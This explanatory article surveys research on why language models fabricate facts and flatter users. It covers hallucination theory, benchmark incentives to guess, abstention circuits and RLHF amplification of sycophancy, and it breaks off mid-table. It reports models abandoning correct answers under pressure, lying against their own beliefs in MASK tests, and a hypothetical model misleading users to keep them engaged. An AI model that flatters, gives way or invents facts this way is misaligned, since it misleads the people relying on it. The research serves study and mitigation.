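# Can language models be reliably kept from inventing facts and flattering users, and what does that mean for serious uses?

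## What do fabrication, sycophancy and guardrails mean?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models into chat assistants that people use to look up facts, draft documents and get advice. The assistants' answers are not fully reliable because they are sometimes false but confidently worded, and sometimes tailored to what the user wants to hear.

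OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong. Anyone who had copied one into a bibliography would have cited a dissertation that Kalai never wrote. Sycophancy can appear in a single exchange. For example, a model might correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then apologise and agree when the user objects, without evidence, that it is Sydney.

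Making up the dissertation title is fabrication, while giving up the correct answer, Canberra, is sycophancy. They have different causes, and a measure that helps against one may have no effect on the other.

### Fabrication

A fabrication is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Most of the literature calls it a hallucination, and researchers use both words loosely. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, uses "fabrication" only for unverifiable statements with no basis in established knowledge, such as those about a made-up person or concept, and puts statements that contradict established knowledge in a separate category. The wider sense is more practical because a wrong date and a nonexistent court case do harm in the same way, by misleading readers who can't spot the error from the wording.

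Some researchers also use the term confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it when a model answers without the knowledge to support an answer, so that its reply changes between attempts. Kalai's three dissertations fit that description. But a model can also repeat the same falsehood every time, so a consistent answer isn't necessarily true.

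Many wrong answers are not fabrications. When a model miscounts the letters in a word, it has all the information it needs but makes a mistake in using it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace this error to the way models represent text, as chunks called tokens instead of single letters. But a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday that never appeared in its training text. Kalai and colleagues group both kinds of mistake as "errors", which suits a mathematical proof, but the two need different safeguards. A few lines of code can count letters, while a missing birthday requires a reference source or an admission of ignorance.

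A false claim can also come from outside the model. Training text contains errors, and a document the model fetches may be wrong or out of date. A model that repeats such a claim is copying it rather than inventing it. Better sources would reduce these errors but would not end fabrication. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretrained models will state some falsehoods even after training on error-free text.

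Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's own belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Whether a program has beliefs is contested, so they ask the model about a fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They also ask in a setting that gives the model a reason to say otherwise, such as drafting a press statement. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if its statement departs from its belief. Across 27 models, those with more training computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models are now old, but the distinction holds. One weakness of the test is that Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into their scenarios and do not check for it separately.

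A reader usually cannot tell from the text alone which of these has happened, because each can produce the same sentence. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have had no good information and completed a familiar pattern, which would be fabrication. It may have had mixed or negative evidence and gone along with the user's apparent belief, which would be sycophancy. Or it may have had a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief served. Shi and colleagues regard fabrication, and most sycophancy in current models, as side effects of training with no goal behind them. They allow that sycophancy could become strategic if a model represented agreement as a way to earn good ratings.

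### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the evidence or the merits warrant. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the word implies calculated insincerity for personal gain. Most recent research ignores motive and looks only at outputs, which seems sensible because intent can't be determined from a chat log.

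It still leaves a wide range of behaviours. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted what they found by whether the model responds to the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. The table gives the resulting eight categories and the number of papers that cover each. One paper can count in several categories.

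| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: abilities and character | Person: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | Abandons a correct answer in favour of the user's error (44) | Adopts or endorses the user's opinion (30) | Praises the user or the user's work (12) | Endorses an emotional reaction, warranted or not (11) |
| **Implicit** | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) | Selects evidence or hedges in the user's favour (16) | Defers, or lowers its standards (1) | Avoids feedback that might cause discomfort (5) |

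Researchers have concentrated on the top left corner, where scoring is easiest because there is a right answer and the model either keeps it or drops it. Even there, the flip rate, meaning how often a model drops its first answer after a user objects, does not measure sycophancy by itself, because changing an answer after an objection is often the right thing to do. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, count only cases where the model gives the right answer to a neutral version of the question. For multiple-choice questions, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also requires the model to be right after the experimenters swap the options, which removes some lucky guesses. The sycophancy rate is then the share of these known answers that at least one wrong opinion from the user can overturn.

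Matters of opinion have no correct answer to check against. One proposal that Ye and colleagues describe compares the model with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Any shift toward the user's view beyond what that reasoner would make counts as sycophancy. The difficulty is then deciding what the ideal reasoner would conclude. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) instead draws the line where accommodating the user starts to compromise the answer's integrity, and grades cases by how severe the loss is.

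Experts disagree about which behaviours are sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related topics to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% of them agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, their individual ratings varied widely. Agreement between single raters was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. Only the average over the whole panel gave a stable ranking.

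The Canberra case, changing from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback, scored highest at 2.13, ahead of selective use of information to support the user's opinion (1.75) and unwarranted praise (1.74). Leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored only 0.39, and deferential language 0.21. Surprisingly, the panel was almost neutral on a model that moves from a wrong answer to the right one after pushback, which is what a user should want. Broadly, the experts recognised deference to a user's views whether it was open or subtle, but deference to the user's person only when it was open. That last pattern is fragile, because it lost statistical significance when Ye and colleagues treated all negative ratings as neutral, and the panel was mostly academic and two-thirds American.

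Tests that measure different kinds of sycophancy can rank the same model differently. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which disputes a model's factual answers, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests for validation and framing in personal advice. Both rankings can be right, so a company that announces a less sycophantic model may have made it less likely to give in on facts without making it flatter users less. SB 1119, a California bill on companion chatbots for children, defines excessive sycophancy by its likely effect, impairing a user's autonomy or decisions, and does not specify which behaviours have that effect.

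### Training, abstention and guardrails

Developers make an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. Nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false, so the model learns what fluent writing looks like and learns facts most reliably when the text repeats them.

Post-training turns this model that continues text into an assistant, using example answers, human ratings and automatic rewards, such as those for code that passes its tests. Because human ratings are slow to collect, developers often train a second model, the reward model, on people's comparisons of answers. The reward model then scores large numbers of the assistant's answers, and training adjusts the assistant to get higher scores. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference. Of the experts surveyed by Ye and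 colleagues, 88.7% saw this kind of training as the primary cause of sycophancy.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one abstains on 30 and gets 10 wrong, while the other answers everything and gets 40 wrong. Both get the same score for plain accuracy, which is what most popular tests measure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a system has succeeded if it detects that its reasoning lacks support and then abstains or hands the case to a person. Useful abstention depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

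A guardrail is any measure meant to prevent a bad output. It can be applied at five points, one of which is training. For instance, developers can train a model on examples in which it sticks to a correct answer under pressure.

Another is the instructions that accompany a question, which Kalai and colleagues propose should state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, then a model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average by answering. That is more than zero only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

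Retrieval fetches documents for the model to answer from. It supplies missing facts, but helps little when the model had the right answer and gave it up. It can also fail in new ways. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure and presents it to a technician as current. The technician accepts it, and no single component appears to have failed.

Output checks examine an answer after the model has produced it. In a simple version that Kalai and colleagues tried, the model answers twice, the same model judges whether the two answers agree, and the system abstains if they do not. On four leading models of 2025, this reduced the number of wrong answers but also the number of correct ones. Human review comes last, when a person checks the answer before anyone acts on it.

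The residual error rate is the share of outputs that are still wrong after every guardrail. Multiplying the model's error rate by the share of errors each guardrail misses gives this rate only if the guardrails fail independently. For example, if a model errs on 5% of answers, a check misses a tenth of those errors and a reviewer misses a tenth of what remains, then 0.05% of answers would still be wrong. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and a tired reviewer can be swayed by a fluent answer, so the reviewer's misses are hardly independent either.

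### Three meanings of "reliable"

People often call a model reliable when its average error rate is low, but that average can hide how often the model fails when a question is repeated or slightly varied. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When each model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, sixteen answers in all, the five succeeded on an average of 85.8% of families.

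Purely random slips would have done more damage. At 97% per answer, independent errors would leave only about 61% of families without a mistake. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, and a good average is little comfort to a user whose work happens to consist of those. (The exam mostly tests perception and reasoning, and its makers chose questions that some model had already failed, so these figures are not estimates of fabrication.)

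In a more demanding sense, the word means a low error rate in the worst conditions the model will meet. Those conditions might be obscure questions for fabrication and an insistent user for sycophancy. Aviation and nuclear engineers already think this way, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow from them in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ask whether a system behaves the same on repeated runs, whether it holds up when inputs or tools change, whether its stated confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm those failures do. They leave harm out of their overall score because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still average well. For comparison, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

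The strictest sense is a guarantee, a proven limit on the error rate, which a statistical method called conformal prediction can provide. The developer takes questions with known answers, scores the model's uncertainty on each, and sets a cut-off for what the system may assert so that, say, no more than 10% of outputs contain a falsehood. The limit also holds for new questions if they come from the same mix.

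Even then, the usual guarantee holds only on average across questions. A system can meet an overall error limit of 10% while getting 2% of the easiest four-fifths of questions wrong and 42% of the hardest fifth. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) proposes a cut-off that varies with the question, so that the guarantee also covers hard questions.

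Whichever sense a supplier means, Pan, Hong and Xie hold that the claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence can also become outdated. If a hospital tested an assistant in March and the supplier has changed the model since then, the hospital may have no valid error rate for it in June.

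## Why do language models invent facts?

The most developed explanation of fabrication comes from Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which released the paper as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses, and that the tests that developers use afterwards reward it for continuing to guess. They support the claim about pretraining with theorems, but their claim about tests is an argument about incentives, and experiments support only part of it.

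The behaviour is easy to reproduce. OpenAI's preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### From generating text to judging it

A model can easily avoid stating falsehoods by always replying "I don't know" or by only reciting passages from an error-free training text. Such a model is useless at predicting new text, though, and pretraining rewards prediction. A proof therefore has to show that a model that predicts well will also make errors. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing generation with the yes-or-no task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Learning theorists have studied such tasks for decades, and the known causes of failure at them also give reason to expect false statements from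 language models.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. The training text contains only valid ones. Now build a quiz in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The theorem links the quiz result to the model's own output:

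error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is in *E*. The misclassification rate is the share of quiz items the model sorts wrongly. The ratio of valid texts to errors, |*V*|/|*E*|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last symbol, *δ*, measures miscalibration over the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*| each. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives this set and the set's real share of the training distribution.

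The proof covers both ways of failing the quiz. The first is to give a falsehood a probability above 1/|*E*|. Errors make up half the quiz and are all equally likely, so that falsehood appears in the quiz with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|). The model therefore generates it at least twice as often as the quiz presents it, which explains the factor of two. The second is to give true texts a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. If the model is well calibrated, the total probability it gives to all texts rated this low must match their share of the training distribution. The true texts among them can receive at most |*V*|/|*E*| in total, so the rest must go to errors.

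Suppose a model has no way of knowing the birthdays of 1,000 people. There are 1,000 true statements about their birthdays and 364,000 false ones. The model spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000, which puts each just under the cut-off of 1/364,000, so it classifies every statement as an error. It gets the false half of the quiz right and the true half wrong, for a misclassification rate of 0.5. Here *δ* is zero, and the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

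The bound would be uninformative if *δ* were large, but pretraining tends to keep *δ* small. If a model gave the high-rated texts too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training makes corrections that simple. The argument does not depend on the model producing one word at a time or on the network's design.

### Facts that appear only once

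Birthdays are hard for a language model because nothing else about a person predicts them. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can get new cases right, but it can learn an arbitrary fact only by seeing it. Nobody can count what is missing from a body of text, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once estimates the probability that the next item will be new.

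Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in much the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of new statements will be about people whose birthdays the text doesn't give. Statisticians call this share the missing mass.

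A calibrated model assigns the same proportion of its probability, about 20%, to birthdays that were not in its training text. Because 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, nearly all of that probability goes to false birthdays. A pretrained model should therefore invent an answer for at least about 20% of birthdays. Country capitals appear constantly in training text, so the share that appears only once is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

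The exact version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the once-seen share, leaving out training examples that abstain, |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* is again miscalibration. For birthdays, 2/|*E*| comes to about half a percentage point. The term in *N* can matter a great deal more. With a million examples it is about 12 percentage points, which would reduce the guaranteed minimum from 20% to about 8% even for a perfectly calibrated model. With a billion it is half a point, and the minimum is about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the once-seen share, so no general bound could be much higher.

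The theorem assumes that people ask about each subject as often as the training text covers it. People who mostly ask about obscure subjects should expect more invented facts.

An earlier result covers a narrower case. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered a pretrained, calibrated model that generates statements without any question to answer. They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

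fabrication rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a post about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, on what day and why. If half of such posts occur only once, then about half of the posts of this kind that a calibrated model generates will be false.

The calibration that leads to falsehoods in these theorems concerns how often a model generates each statement, whereas the calibration that helps a model abstain concerns how well it judges its chance of being right. A model could give a guessed birthday a 1 in 365 chance of being right and decline to answer instead of fabricating one. This is why Kalai and Vempala warn, despite their title, against reading the bound as proof that fabrication is inevitable. Post-training can reduce fabrication while making a model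 less calibrated. They point to GPT-4, whose confidence on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less closely afterwards.

### How well the theory holds up

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on bigram models, simple programs that choose each item based on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, fabrication rose from about 0% to about 50%. Fabrication stayed below the share of once-seen facts because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts from that share, also rose.

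In language models that they trained further on short biographies, they then made calibration worse on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut fabrication by up to 40%, with a significant reduction in six of the eight set-ups they tried. Both results fit the theory, but the strength of the relationship changed with the type and size of model and with the data. The once-seen share shows which kinds of fact are risky, and it would be a mistake to use it as a formula for a given model's error rate. (The journal lists Kalai and Vempala as the study's reviewers.)

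The theory explains invented references less well. Authors, publishers and indexes repeat a paper's title many times, so the once-seen share should be low, yet models are notorious for making up citations. Kalai and colleagues reply that their bound is only a minimum, and suggest that the cause here is a poor model, meaning one that does not represent the material well enough. Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which picks each word from the previous two. If a sentence begins with "She" or "He" and continues "was completely out of", the model can use only the words "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

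A modern model has no such narrow window, but it must fit a vast number of titles, along with everything else, into a limited number of parameters. This is a plausible explanation for invented citations, though nobody has proved it for them as the theorem does for birthdays. It suggests using a plain database of titles built from the same training text, which would not have this problem.

Another objection is to the assumption that every statement absent from the training text is equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper that adopts the same framework, explains the assumption by saying that a model has no reliable signal outside its training text to tell facts from falsehoods. This is reasonable for facts about sandwiches. But in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that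 if it held in science, discovery would be practically impossible, because a model could almost never state a truth it had not already read. Models have contributed to new results in mathematics.

Their revision adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the evidence makes plausible but doesn't settle. If half the statements on the frontier are true, a model that makes such statements will on average produce one falsehood for each new truth. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct new proposals. The bound for birthdays still holds under this revision. But a developer who suppressed every unsupported guess would also lose some true ones, which matters more to a research laboratory than to a registry office.

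### Why later training preserves the guessing

Post-training could in principle remove these guesses, and then they would matter little to users. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that never fabricates because it answers only with a calculator or from a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. On this view, fabrication is inevitable only for base models, which have gone through pretraining alone. (Arguments from the limits of computation are separate.) Finished assistants still fabricate, and Kalai and his co-authors blame the way developers score them.

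If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Over 1,000 such questions, it gains about 100 points by guessing and makes about 900 false statements with no penalty. Guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance is 1%. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

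Nine of the ten prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". They include SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions. The exception is WildBench, where another model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user scores 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some fabrication scores 5 or 6, so a bluff can still score higher than an admission of ignorance.

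Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This does not solve the problem, because a model that got every question wrong while stating 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

Accuracy can be misleading, as tests of two OpenAI models show. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. They first ran it without mentioning the scoring, then told the models to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

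| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary version of the test, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many false statements. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so its lower score on the ordinary version came from caution and not from knowing less. With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell by 61.7 percentage points and its correct answers rose by 5.8, so only about one in ten of the additional answers was right, almost exactly the 10% rate in the example above.

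### Putting a price on wrong answers

The proposed remedy is the stated penalty for wrong answers described earlier. For answering to be worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer must lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. A model with a probability *p* of being right then scores (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) points on average by answering, which is more than the 0 points for abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives this average at three levels of confidence.

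| Chance of being right | *t* = 0.5 (error costs 1) | *t* = 0.9 (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | −8.0 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.5 |

The 10% guess now loses heavily. Whether to answer at 60% depends on the size of the penalty, so the question has to state it. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under strict marking and a bold one under lenient marking, so no single model is best in general unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting to it. India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT also took marks off for wrong answers, and candidates knew the rule in advance.

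Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They combined it with a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no mention of scoring, adding the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. But if scoring deducts a point for each error, the same answers score 0.05 without the check and 0.28 with it. All four models followed this pattern.

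Stating the one-point penalty also raised scores without any check, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. When the question included the scoring rule, the check improved results at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is less impressive, because abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, and Kalai and colleagues replaced the check there with one that picks the better of the two answers.

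The results are more worrying with penalties of 3 and 9 points. Without the check, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by refusing every question. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose (Kalai and colleagues report one exception), but not nearly enough. Stating the stakes clearly doesn't help much if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

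### Evidence from inside the models

Studies of a model's internal activity can show whether it lacks the information it needs to abstain or has that information and fails to act on it. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced part of the process that leads its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer or abstain. The study examined features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features, active by default, pushes the model towards saying that it can't answer. Features that respond to familiar names switch this group off.

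The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model replied that Batkin played chess. The same failure can happen without intervention if a name is familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining but the model has not learned the particular fact.

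In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how ten open models from five families choose between answering and abstaining. They gave each model both answerable and unanswerable questions, such as reading exercises where the passage does not contain the answer. Just before the model produced its first word, they compared the scores of its most likely opening for an answer and its most likely opening for an abstention. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

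When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, this difference ranked them correctly 81% of the time on average. But it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

To find where the decision to answer or abstain arises, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network and looked for components that resisted being opened or closed. A median of 5.2% of components mattered to the decision. Those that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention act mostly in the last fifth of the network, often too weakly to reverse the tendency to answer that has already built up. Moderately strengthening the abstention components cut answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to about 42% of answerable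 questions. Even strengthening them a thousandfold did not stop the unsupported answers.

The components' roles are less distinct than their labels suggest. Disabling the components that promote answering turned far more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions, apparently because the model needs those components to tell the two kinds of question apart.

A small program that read these components was right about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the model was, and it reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. For this sort of question at least, part of the problem is that models fail to use information they already have. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which include many of the fabrications that people complain about. Their main models were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, although the gains carried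 over to two larger ones.

These findings fit the incentive account only loosely. Rewards for guessing could produce a network in which the tendency to answer arises early and the check on it arises late. But all ten models had already undergone post-training, so the experiment can't show whether those rewards caused the imbalance. The models also wrongly abstained on about a third of answerable questions, which would be surprising if training had simply taught them always to guess.

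### Disputes over the incentive account

This argument will still apply to models with web search and more knowledge, though they will have less need to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will always lack an available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. When a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring still favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

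Kalai and colleagues want the tests that already dominate the rankings to penalize wrong answers. Another suggestion is to leave those tests alone and add special ones for fabrication, but this may not change which models rank highest. If a model gains on one fabrication test by abstaining and loses on nine accuracy tests for the same reason, it still ranks lower overall. Several fabrication tests already exist, and they have attracted little attention.

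They also concede that hardly anyone who asks a chatbot a question adds that a wrong answer will lose it nine points, so a model could learn to behave well when the penalty is stated and keep guessing when it isn't. Tests could instead apply a suitable penalty without announcing it and let the model infer how serious an error would be, but someone would then have to decide how much worse a wrong elevator capacity is than a wrong acronym. The three-way marking is also crude, with no category for "probably 1982", a request for more detail, or a biography with one wrong date among thirty correct ones.

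Kalai and colleagues' argument is weakest where it moves from how tests are scored to how models behave. They state that developers optimise test scores throughout development, which is hard to doubt, and they show that accuracy would lead a developer to prefer the model that guesses more. But they did not train otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules and compare how often each one guessed. Their own example also only partly supports them. GPT-5-mini scored below an older model because it abstained on 63% of SimpleQA, but OpenAI released it anyway, so accuracy scores evidently do not force a company to release a model that guesses.

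## Why do language models flatter and give way?

Training on people's ratings is the usual explanation for sycophancy, and it is partly right. Raters reward agreement to some extent, and training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. But many models already give way to users before any ratings enter their training. Models also change their answers in response to sources other than the user, so some apparent sycophancy may come from weighing evidence poorly.

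### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views, and then used the labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The crowdworkers also favored truthful answers.

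The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and prepared different replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. Explained corrections usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

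This was a stress test, because each agreeable answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. Well-written falsehoods persuaded them even though the misconceptions were someone else's, so vanity can't explain their mistakes.

As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning with this reward model, its feedback became more biased and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model only to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, some kinds of sycophancy declined. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

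### How a slight bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their account begins with raters comparing two answers to a user who holds a false belief. The developer fits a reward model so that the gap between the two rewards reproduces the raters' votes. In the most common version,

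chance that raters choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If raters choose the agreeable answer about 62% of the time, its reward comes out 0.5 higher than the correction's.

Training then raises the model's average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The best possible result has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ penalty)

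If the two answers are equally likely before training and the penalty is 0.25, the odds in favour of the agreeable answer after training are e^(0.5 ÷ 0.25), or e², about 7.4 to 1. The model then agrees with the false belief 88% of the time, although the raters were split only 62 to 38. With a penalty of 1, it would match the raters' split, and with a penalty of 0.1, it would agree more than 99% of the time.

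The increase also depends on how often the original model gave the agreeable answer. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same reward and the penalty of 0.25 would raise that to about 7%. The rate rises by the most percentage points on questions where the original model was undecided.

A majority of votes for agreement is not enough to cause this, because a few corrections that raters strongly prefer can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement. Suppose one agreeable answer competes with ten different corrections. It gets 60% of the votes against each of nine corrections, but only 1% against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The agreeable answer wins 54% of all votes, but its reward is lower than the corrections' average reward because the formula turns the 1% result into a very large gap.

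Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger sample increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. This difference between questions could explain the mixed results for Claude 2.

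The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so its percentages illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how a particular assistant will behave. It also does not explain why raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an agreeable answer may seem kinder, or that raters may share the user's misconception. If raters prefer answers that match their own views, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested this.

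### How biased are the ratings?

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and Sharma and colleagues did not separate those cases from the rest when they analysed the 15,000 pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates them in three collections of human comparisons, including HH-RLHF, the source of the 15,000 pairs. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

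| | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers in the role of the user) | Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
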